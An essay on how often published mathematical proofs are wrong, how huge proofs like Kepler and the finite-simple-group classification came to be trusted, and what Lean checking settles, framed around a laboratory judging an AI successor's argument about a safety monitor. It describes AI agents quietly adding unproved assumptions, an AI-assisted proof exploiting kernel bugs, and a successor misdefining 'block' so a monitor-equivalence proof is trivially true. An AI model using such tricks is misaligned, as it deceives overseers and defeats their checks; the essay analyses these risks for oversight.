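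A study for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used a stricter method. The researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract each paper's main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples, which are much easier to verify than a general complaint about a proof. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives the results for 656 preprints posted between January 2025 and July 2026:

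- In 36% of papers the model found no counterexample.
- In 28% the author's intention was clear but the theorem was false as literally worded.
- In 30% there was an error with a simple repair.
- In 6% a central claim needed reworking.

Nearly two-thirds of the papers had a main theorem that was false as written, but few were seriously wrong. The method looks for counterexamples, so it cannot detect a bad proof of a true theorem. The 6% is therefore more comparable to Lamport's 13% for false results than to his figure of one third. Most of these papers had not been peer reviewed.

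Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, only two (1.5%) had a major error. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks the rate is low probably because some authors had already run an AI check and corrected the errors it found. He also suggests that AI may have written parts of the newer papers, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. The second explanation would worry an overseer, because the measured error rate would fall even if the papers were no more accurate.

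*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. In seven of them, the theorem was false as stated because the author had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The people who translated the theorems into formal language made mistakes in 11.

DeepMind's much larger project, which produced the example about loss functions, rewrote about 28,000 papers and marked a key result "refuted" in 1,109 of them, about 4%. 新智元 reports DeepMind's warning that a mismatch does not prove the original paper wrong, since Gemini may have refuted its own mistranslation. AI agents had reviewed the results, but nobody had yet contacted the papers' authors.

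In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas of research. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, and he confirmed all five. One was his own paper, in which the proof of Theorem 17 described certain objects incorrectly, though the theorem still seems to hold. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems. But five flags are a small sample. Even if only 55% of such flags were real, all five would be real about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed.

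### Why flawed proofs often reach true conclusions

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, collected many cases of mathematical error in the essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and noticed that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims. Bergman's reviews suggest the same, since he reported no false results in 17 of the 28 flawed papers. Branwen also retells the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's story that the publishers of David Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. She repaired every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for one late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets.

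One explanation is that mathematicians choose what to prove. They usually test a conjecture on examples first and only put serious work into a proof once they expect it to succeed. Suppose 90% of the claims they set out to prove are true, and half of the resulting proofs are wrong. Even if a wrong proof provides no evidence at all, 95% of the published claims will be true, because all of the claims with correct proofs are true and so are 90% of the rest. In this example, mathematicians' judgement about what to prove already makes 90% of the claims true, and the proofs raise that share by only five percentage points.

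Branwen also suggests that mathematicians may reason more reliably than they write, so the reasoning behind a faulty proof may be better than the proof itself. The way people classify errors probably contributes to the imbalance too. Voevodsky's lemma was false as stated, but his case looks like a flawed proof of a true claim because the theorems that depended on the lemma survived. Branwen's evidence is anecdotal, so nobody can say how large the imbalance is.

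Mathematicians' expectations can also mislead them. By the 1980s they had found certain unusual shapes, manifolds with Arf–Kervaire invariant 1, in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, each 2 less than a power of 2. Many mathematicians expected the pattern to continue and built a large body of conjectures on it. In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that no such shapes exist in dimension 254 or above.

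An overseer should be cautious about applying Branwen's observation to a successor. Mathematicians can drop a conjecture that starts to look false, but B did not choose its claim about the monitor because it looked true. The laboratory's million matching tests could easily miss a rare hole, much as the results in the first five dimensions gave no sign of what happens at 254. If B's argument has a serious flaw, the laboratory has less reason than a reader of Hilbert to expect the conclusion to be true anyway.

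### Bernstein's proposal for measuring the error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from collections of known errors, because nobody knows how many papers people checked to find them. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), by Richard Brent, surveys mistakes by eminent mathematicians and some of his own. Bernstein's list includes counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups. AI-written papers have begun to add to such collections. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes three such papers.

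Bernstein's 2025 paper argues that the existing evidence is too weak to rule out either an error rate below 1% or one above 50%. He proposes to settle the matter for one defined pool of papers in three steps:

1. Draw 100 papers at random from the pool.
2. For each paper, either write a proof of its theorems that a computer can check or publish a counterexample to some step of its argument.
3. Calculate a range for the error rate of the whole pool.

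If 30 of the 100 papers were wrong, the rate for the pool would be between about 22% and 40%, with 95% confidence. If none were, it would be below about 3%. Both treatments might leave a few papers undecided, but this would matter little unless the true rate was close to 0% or 100%. If 25 papers were wrong, 65 correct and 10 undecided, the sample's error rate would be between 25% and 35%.

Bernstein's method would avoid most of the problems with the earlier estimates. A random sample would remove the bias in the choice of papers, and readers would not have to trust anyone's opinion of a proof. Bernstein also counts every false step, even an easily corrected one, because people disagree about which errors are serious. His figure would include many slips and would probably be higher than Lamport's for the same papers. Someone would have to sort the errors afterwards to learn how often the conclusions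 were false.

His first pool consists of 2024 preprints about algorithms for attacking cryptographic systems. He publishes the rule for generating the random numbers that select the papers, so anyone can check his selection. He took a few weeks to formalise each of four of his own recent papers, and he expects the average to fall below a week. The first paper in the sample presented an analysis as proven when part of it relied on plausible but unproved assumptions.

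A laboratory could measure B's error rate in the same way, by drawing 100 of B's past arguments at random and requiring a formal proof or a counterexample for each. The result would apply only to arguments of the kind sampled.

### How much certainty to demand

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that any error rate above zero makes an AI system that writes papers unusable for mathematics. If a system wrote 100 papers a day and 99 were completely correct, a mathematician would have to check all of them to find the bad one, and might still miss it. The essay argues that ten papers a year with formal proofs would be better. It also raises the objection that 99% may already be better than the published literature.

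That objection is strong. If Lamport's figures are even roughly right, mathematicians have built much successful work on a literature in which far more than 1% of papers contain serious errors. They can tolerate this partly because they can repair most of the errors, and partly because important results get more scrutiny as people use them. An overseer who demands zero errors from a successor's informal reasoning therefore expects more than human experts provide. But human reliability may not be good enough for every decision.

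Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why high stakes change the answer. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let C mean that the catastrophe happens and S that the argument is sound. Then

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

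Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if a flawed argument left only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the total would be about 11 times the report's figure.

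The chance that an argument is flawed limits how much confidence it can provide, however small the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10^(−40) that the machine would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Nothing in the history of human argument suggests that people can reason about physics that reliably.

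An earlier argument about accelerator safety had a flaw. Before the RHIC accelerator began work on Long Island, physicists argued that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, far greater than the risk they calculated. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw after RHIC had been running for five years. They repaired the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so this too was a flawed argument for a conclusion that seems true.

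Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw in a report could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated. They reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher. Another objection is that the same reasoning would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, since no argument for its safety is perfect. But nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster as letting go, whereas a new accelerator or monitor has known ways to go wrong.

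They recommend finding further arguments that would fail for different reasons. For example, a 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly evaporate. It added that if they did not, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. It also argued that even stable, uncharged black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

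The laboratory could likewise ask for a second argument about the monitor. But if there was a 0.1% chance that both arguments used the same wrong definition of "block", the chance that both would fail would be at least 0.1%, and more arguments from B with that definition would not lower that minimum.

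## How very long proofs came to be accepted

Mathematicians have sometimes had to decide whether to rely on a proof that nobody had checked in full. They accepted proofs of the Kepler conjecture and of the classification of finite simple groups on partial evidence, and computers have since checked both theorems. Most mathematicians have not accepted Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, although a journal published it. The laboratory has to make the same kind of decision about B's three thousand pages.

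### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. The balls in that arrangement fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. To state the conjecture exactly, take balls of radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres. For every such V there is a constant c such that, for every r of at least 1,

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

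A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing both sides by r³ gives roughly the share of the container that the balls fill. That share is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks towards zero as the container grows.

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. The Berkeley mathematician Wu-Yi Hsiang had also claimed a proof around 1990, and Hales had published explicit counterexamples to Hsiang's work. Mathematicians were right to reject Hsiang's argument, even though the conjecture was true. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the dispute made the field "toxic" for a few years, and that he hoped journals would deal with his own proof quickly.

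The proof combines about 300 pages of text with three computer programs:

1. The text divides space into cells, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its neighbours.
2. The text shows that the neighbours in any counterexample would form a network with certain properties. One program lists every such network, and the original list had more than 5,000.
3. For each network, a second program shows that no real arrangement of balls fits it.
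4. A third program proves the hundreds of inequalities that the other steps need.

A later version of the proof starts more simply, by giving each neighbouring ball a score that falls steadily from 1, if it touches the central ball, to 0, if the two centres are 2.52 radii apart. The proof has to show that the scores never add up to more than 12. In Kepler's arrangement, each ball touches 12 others and the next nearest centres are about 2.83 radii away, so the total is exactly 12.

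The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the 1998 proof to twelve referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Hales writes that they became exhausted and quit. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy under which "the computer part may not be checked line-by-line". Referees would instead examine how the authors had guarded against error.

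The referees had checked many individual assertions and found each one essentially correct. Those checks alone could not have justified 99% certainty. If the referees had tested 300 assertions chosen at random and found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%, and an argument with 5,000 assertions could still contain 50 mistakes. Their confidence presumably came mostly from the overall approach, which they thought would still work after any mistakes they had missed were corrected.

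### What Flyspeck corrected

Hales grew frustrated with the delay and in 2003 announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. Teams in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years. The inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours to verify, and a second run on other machines gave identical results.

*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant one was in the proof of the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the text. Hales and several collaborators had already described and repaired it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009).

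The team also found a bug in the original program that listed the networks. The program never ran the faulty lines during the 1998 proof, so its list was correct. But when Hales changed the definitions for the new version, the same bug made an early draft miss two networks. An overseer could make a similar mistake by taking B's correct result on one problem as evidence that its method is safe to reuse on the next.

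Flyspeck showed that the referees had been right about the theorem, but it did not check the proof they had read, because Hales had rewritten it almost completely. He and his colleagues say they cannot assert that the original is free of errors.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a member of the collection. The 24 rotations of a cube form a group. A group N contained in it, called a subgroup, is normal if doing any rotation g, then a member of N, then undoing g always gives a member of N. The half-turns about the three axes through opposite faces, together with the identity (the rotation that moves nothing), form a normal subgroup. A group is simple if it has more than one element and its only normal subgroups are itself and the one containing just the identity. Every finite group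 breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes.

The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Finding these groups was much easier than proving that none are missing. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein drew up a 16-step plan for the proof in 1972. He called the effort the "Thirty Years War", according to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995).

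The proof was still incomplete when Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was finished. For the class of quasithin groups, he had relied on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with another case that earlier authors had overlooked.

Mathematicians used the classification theorem throughout this period. One consequence is that if a group of shuffles of a pack of cards can send any six cards to any six positions, in any order, then it contains at least half of all possible shuffles. Many authors stated in their papers when a result depended on the classification, so that readers would know what to reconsider if the classification turned out to be wrong. The laboratory could label whatever depends on B's argument in the same way.

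Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon also began to write a second, more orderly proof. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022) list mistakes in the book series that presents this proof, and thank 18 named readers. Most are misprints and small omissions. But one lemma in the seventh volume relied on the full strength of a theorem that the series neither proves nor includes among its accepted background results. The lemma was true, but the authors could not use it without that theorem, so they had to replace most of a section.

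### Twenty-four days in October 2026

Axiom, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, produced the first complete formal proof of the classification in October 2026. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Axiom's staff divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Dozens of AI agents then claimed tasks, broke them into smaller ones and wrote proofs in Lean. Early on, some agents completed tasks by quietly adding unproved assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on them. After 24 days the project had about 43.1 million lines. As Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out, about 5,600 of those lines define the terms in the theorem, and nobody is known to have checked all of these by hand.

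The agents found hundreds of problems in the published literature. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. One was in the book that had closed the quasithin gap. A lemma in the book stated that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true. But later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the argument to cover the affected cases.

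*FormaTheoria* (2026), from a separate Lean project, reports similar defects. Two books that together prove the odd order theorem, an important part of the classification, contain the same wrong condition, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

### The flaw in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians work out a group's structure from a small part of it. Cook (2026) defines the terms in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. For a finite group G, let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. An involution is an element t, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. Its centraliser, C(t), is the group of all elements that commute with t. G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

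The even permutations of seven objects form a group, A₇, which is unbalanced. Let t swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4, and let C(t) be the subgroup of permutations in A₇ that commute with t. Cycling objects 5, 6 and 7 commutes with t, and these cycles, together with the identity, form a normal subgroup of C(t) with three elements. O(A₇), the largest normal subgroup of A₇ with an odd number of elements, contains only the identity, because A₇ is simple and has an even number of elements. A₇ is unbalanced because C(t) has a normal subgroup of odd order that isn't contained in O(A₇).

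The theorem lists the simple groups that can cause this. Several mathematicians proved parts of it in the 1970s, including Burgoyne in *Finite Groups with Chevalley-Type Components* (1977). Gilman and Solomon described their 1979 paper as "one link in a chain of results". Axiom began with a proof that John Walter published in 1986.

Walter worked with a certain family of simple groups. He assumed that if one starts with a group in the family, takes an involution acting on it, and finds the simple group inside the centraliser, that simple group is also in the family. The agents found a counterexample, which involves matrices:

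- PSL₂(7) consists of the 2-by-2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are whole numbers modulo 7, counting a matrix and its negative as the same. It has 168 elements.
- PSL₂(49) is the corresponding group for entries of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers modulo 7 and i² = −1. It has 58,800 elements.

Replacing i with −i in every matrix is a symmetry of PSL₂(49), and doing it twice changes nothing, so it is an involution. The matrices that stay the same, up to sign, form a group that has PSL₂(7) as its simple part. PSL₂(49) is in Walter's family, but PSL₂(7) is not, as 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains, because the family excludes PSL₂(q) when q is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of 2, such as 7.

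The counterexample refuted a step in Walter's proof but not the theorem itself, so Axiom needed another way to prove it. Borrowing from the second-generation proof would have added many new dependencies. The company consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and a theory that Solomon had published in 1976 suggested a new route. The agents then proved a new result, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which the relevant simple group is preserved in passing between certain subgroups. Together with known results, this yields the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. After the project ended, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that uses only first-generation methods and doesn't need the new result.

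### What a surviving theorem shows

For forty years, mathematicians relied on the classification without knowing that parts of its proof were wrong, though the theorem itself was right. They had some evidence for the theorem that did not depend on Walter's argument. Specialists had looked hard for new simple groups, and anyone who found another sporadic group would have become famous, but none turned up after the 1970s. The experts also knew several ways to reach many of the intermediate results. The shorter route suggests that the tools to repair Walter's proof had been available all along.

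So it was reasonable to rely on the classification before anyone had checked it in full, at least for proving other theorems, where a mistake would have wasted time and caused embarrassment. An overseer should be slower to rely on B's argument. Nobody has spent decades looking for flaws in the new monitor, and if a step fails there may be no expert like Lyons or Solomon to consult. B could probably propose a repair, but the laboratory would then be relying on B to judge its own mistake.

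The survival of one theorem is also weak evidence of how often this kind of trust succeeds. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that mathematicians are right about 99% or 80% of the huge proofs they accept. If one such theorem turns out to be true, the probability of the higher rate rises only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%. Counting the Kepler conjecture as a second success raises it to about 60%. To show with 95% confidence that mathematicians are wrong less than 1% of the time, the overseer would need about 300 successes and no failures.

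These successes are also a biased sample. People spend years formalising a theorem only if they already strongly believe it, so the theorems they formalise are more likely than others to be true. A fair sample would include proofs that mathematicians accepted and later found to be flawed, such as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let R be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so R is 30, much smaller than 128. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for any exponent k above 1, only finitely many sums have c greater than R^k. Since 30^1.4 is about 117, 3 + 125 = 128 is one of these sums for k = 1.4.

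In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory that he had developed largely alone and that hardly anyone else understood. Several number theorists who tried to read the papers reported, independently of one another, that they got stuck at the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

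In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, specialists in neighbouring fields, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. In "Why abc is still a conjecture" (2018), they concluded that the argument for Corollary 3.12 does not work. Mochizuki's theory compares quantities in different copies of the same mathematical objects, and they argued that the comparison proves nothing once one keeps track of how the copies correspond.

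Scholze and Stix thought Mochizuki's proof had a flaw that no small change would fix. A much simplified version of the flaw uses two rulers. Suppose a length reads h on one ruler and 4h on another, because the second ruler's units are a quarter as long, and that an argument limits the difference between the two measurements to 6. Applying that limit to the raw readings means 3h is at most 6, so h is at most 2. But the limit has to apply after converting the units, when the difference is zero whatever h is, so it puts no bound on h.

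Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had created the problem by treating objects as the same when his theory deliberately keeps them distinct. They answered that they could not see how keeping the objects distinct would help. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the simplified argument was still Mochizuki's, and checking individual lines could not settle that.

In 2021 a journal run by Mochizuki's own institute published the papers. He was its editor-in-chief but took no part in handling them. His position made some mathematicians suspicious, but publication in another journal probably wouldn't have settled the matter either. Readers usually accept a referee's approval because they assume that another expert who checked the proof would agree. Here two experts had checked the proof and said exactly where they disagreed with it, and the published version did not explain that point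 to their satisfaction. Scholze repeated the objection in a review of the published papers.

Formalisation could settle the dispute, because a proof assistant accepts a step only if the author states exactly which objects are the same and which are different. In June 2026 a presentation about Lean listed Mochizuki's theory among its mathematical projects and marked three others as completed, but not his. An unfinished formal proof is weak evidence of a gap, since much of the background mathematics may be missing from Lean's libraries. But now that Axiom has formalised the classification in 24 days, the length of Mochizuki's papers is no longer a good reason for delay.

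In 2020 Scholze asked for help formalising one of his own theorems, whose proof had obsessed him for much of the previous year. He wrote, "I still have some small lingering doubts." Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections. The team also simplified the proof, although its members did not fully understand it when they began.

### What changed mathematicians' minds

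Rederiving a result by a different method gave the best evidence. Hales's second proof divided space differently from the first, and Axiom now has two ways to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem. For the abc conjecture, the nearest equivalent was the work of Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, but it did not clarify whether the proof was correct. Joshi developed his own version of Mochizuki's theory and claimed that it repaired the proof, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected his work.

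Simplification is good evidence too, since people can rarely shorten an argument they have misunderstood. Hales's text grew to nearly 600 pages as he prepared it for formalisation, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal, an outsider, found a better way to divide space. His calculations were incomplete, but Hales recognised the improvement and used it to make his text much shorter. By contrast, when Scholze and Stix tried to simplify Mochizuki's argument, Mochizuki said they had destroyed it.

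Flyspeck and Commelin's project also showed that people could explain the proofs to outsiders. Contributors to Flyspeck could prove a lemma from its exact statement without knowing the rest of the argument, and the pieces fitted together. Mochizuki's supporters said readers needed to study his theory at length before judging it. That may be true of a new theory, but it meant that few people could judge the proof without first spending years with those who already believed it.

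Using a theorem tests its conclusion much better than it tests its proof. If the classification had been false, someone might eventually have derived a result that conflicted with a known group. But because it is true, using it could never have exposed Walter's mistake in this way. Mochizuki and several colleagues have used his theory to derive explicit numerical versions of its results, but this has not persuaded people who doubt Corollary 3.12.

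If the laboratory has other people and AI systems rework B's main lemmas, it should also ask B whether their versions are faithful. If B accepts them, the laboratory has learned that the argument does not depend on B's way of putting it. If B rejects every version as a misunderstanding, the laboratory should keep the old monitor running, even though B might be right.

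## What computer checking settles when an AI wrote the proof

If B wrote its argument about the monitor as a formal proof, the laboratory could have a computer check every line. It would not have to find a referee who understood the argument or form an opinion of B. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, argues that this moves the need for trust to the formal statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the checking program. Hiroki Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who thought he had solved a famous problem about magic squares, until he tried to formalise his argument in Lean and found a claim he had never proved.

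### How a kernel checks a proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq use a kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of rules, to make the final check of a proof. In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

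Suppose h is a proof of P, and f is a proof of "if P, then Q". Given the expression f(h), the kernel works out the type of h, confirms that f accepts that type, and concludes that f(h) is a proof of Q. If h were a proof of some other statement, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the expression. The proof of a major theorem is a very large expression made of pieces like this one, and the kernel checks them all.

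An AI system may have guessed the expression, but a correct kernel will reject a bad guess. Developers keep the kernel small so that specialists can study all of it. The much larger programs that help people write proofs can contain mistakes without making any theorem less reliable.

Even a small program can have bugs, so people have written other kernels and run the same proof through several of them. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, Lean 4.36.0, the stable release in November 2026, comes with four kernels besides its own. Chris Bailey wrote one of them, nanoda, in Rust. Another, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of a falsehood. If con-leche accepts everything that Lean's axioms prove, its correctness proof must use some assumption beyond those axioms, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't prove their own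 consistency.

### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel accepted it because the kernel lacked a necessary check.

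Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the discussion site Tildes.

A week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel, also accepted the disproof. It made the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but the disproof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which somebody had reported and fixed a week before the report about Lean. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A prover that can study both kernels can look for one proof that exploits bugs in both, so acceptance by both is weaker evidence than it would be if each kernel failed at random.

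Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the same bug would have let B "prove" that the new monitor blocks everything the old one blocks. People had good reason to doubt a sudden disproof of a famous conjecture, but they would have had less reason to question a proof of something they already expected to be true.

Triggering the bug required bypassing an earlier stage of Lean that rejects the malformed input, so ordinary Lean code could not do it. The bug therefore posed little danger to mathematicians checking their own work, but an overseer cannot assume that an AI system's proof is an honest attempt. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest attempts at a proof, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and recommends stricter checks for them.

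Lean's release notes for 22 July (2026) describe another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's September release notes (2026) describe three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and nanoda had one of them too. The third was in the software that manages the kernel's memory, so a reader who had studied only the kernel's rules would have missed it.

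The developers fixed all five bugs in less than eight weeks. Lean's note on the Collatz fix (2026) also promises more testing and more independent kernels. But if AI models can find holes in a proof checker for its developers, a successor rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted may find them too. An overseer should therefore run several kernels, keep them up to date, and recheck important proofs whenever someone reports a new bug.

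### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained on his blog Xena in November 2026 what people should ask before they believe that an AI-written theorem is correct because Lean checked it. He has four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as people understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
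4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can mostly answer the last three questions. Answering the second requires running the code, which may take a very large machine. The third is separate because code can compile with a step missing. Lean lets authors mark a gap to fill later or add a new axiom. It can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for most mathematics the list should contain only three standard ones. A tool called comparator then checks that the theorem the code proves matches one in a file the overseer trusts. Checking the proof with other kernels helps answer the fourth question.

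The first question usually needs a person. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the statement as well formed.

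That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. It is worse to misstate a claim in a way that makes it easy to prove. Suppose B's formal definition counts an action as blocked only if the monitor rejects it within a millisecond. The old monitor is too slow to do this, so by this definition it blocks nothing. The claim that the new monitor blocks everything the old one blocks would then be true even if the new monitor let every action through. B could prove it in a few lines, and every kernel would correctly accept the proof.

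A person can spot the problem with 0 by reading two lines, but the statement of Axiom's classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the theorem's list of finite simple groups, so the statement would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a proof only rules out mistakes that make the statement false. If one entry on the list were so broad that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

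Buzzard also looked at the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the code made the other papers more reliable. Even if the code made no difference, all three retracted papers would lack code about one time in six if their errors were unrelated, and more often if they shared a single error.

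Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is an achievement in itself, but a reader told that the paper "comes with Lean code" might easily believe that a computer had checked the whole conjecture.

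Even a careful author can overstate what a checked theorem proves. Artificial Wasteland, a website whose Lean code AI models write, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of its own files. Six kernels accepted every file, but the site had to correct 13 statements on its pages that claimed more than the files proved. AI agents also listed twenty further mismatches to deal with later. In most of these, a file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing the definition was supposed to represent. The laboratory could easily make this mistake, because B's theorem would be about a description of the two monitors in Lean. Somebody would have to confirm that the programs the laboratory runs match that description.

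### Theorems whose proofs nobody has read

When a theorem's statement is short and familiar, computer checking can replace much human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, largely on their own, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long. A reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in his first version, and the gap took a year to repair.

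Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, already contained a statement of the theorem, and comparator confirmed that Claude had proved that statement. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. People could therefore answer the first and third of Buzzard's questions without reading any of the 13 million lines.

Compiling the code was harder. Buzzard ran it in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If an overseer could run a check only on equipment supplied by the successor's developer, the overseer would have to trust the equipment too. In this case the code is public, so anyone with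 a large enough computer can repeat the check.

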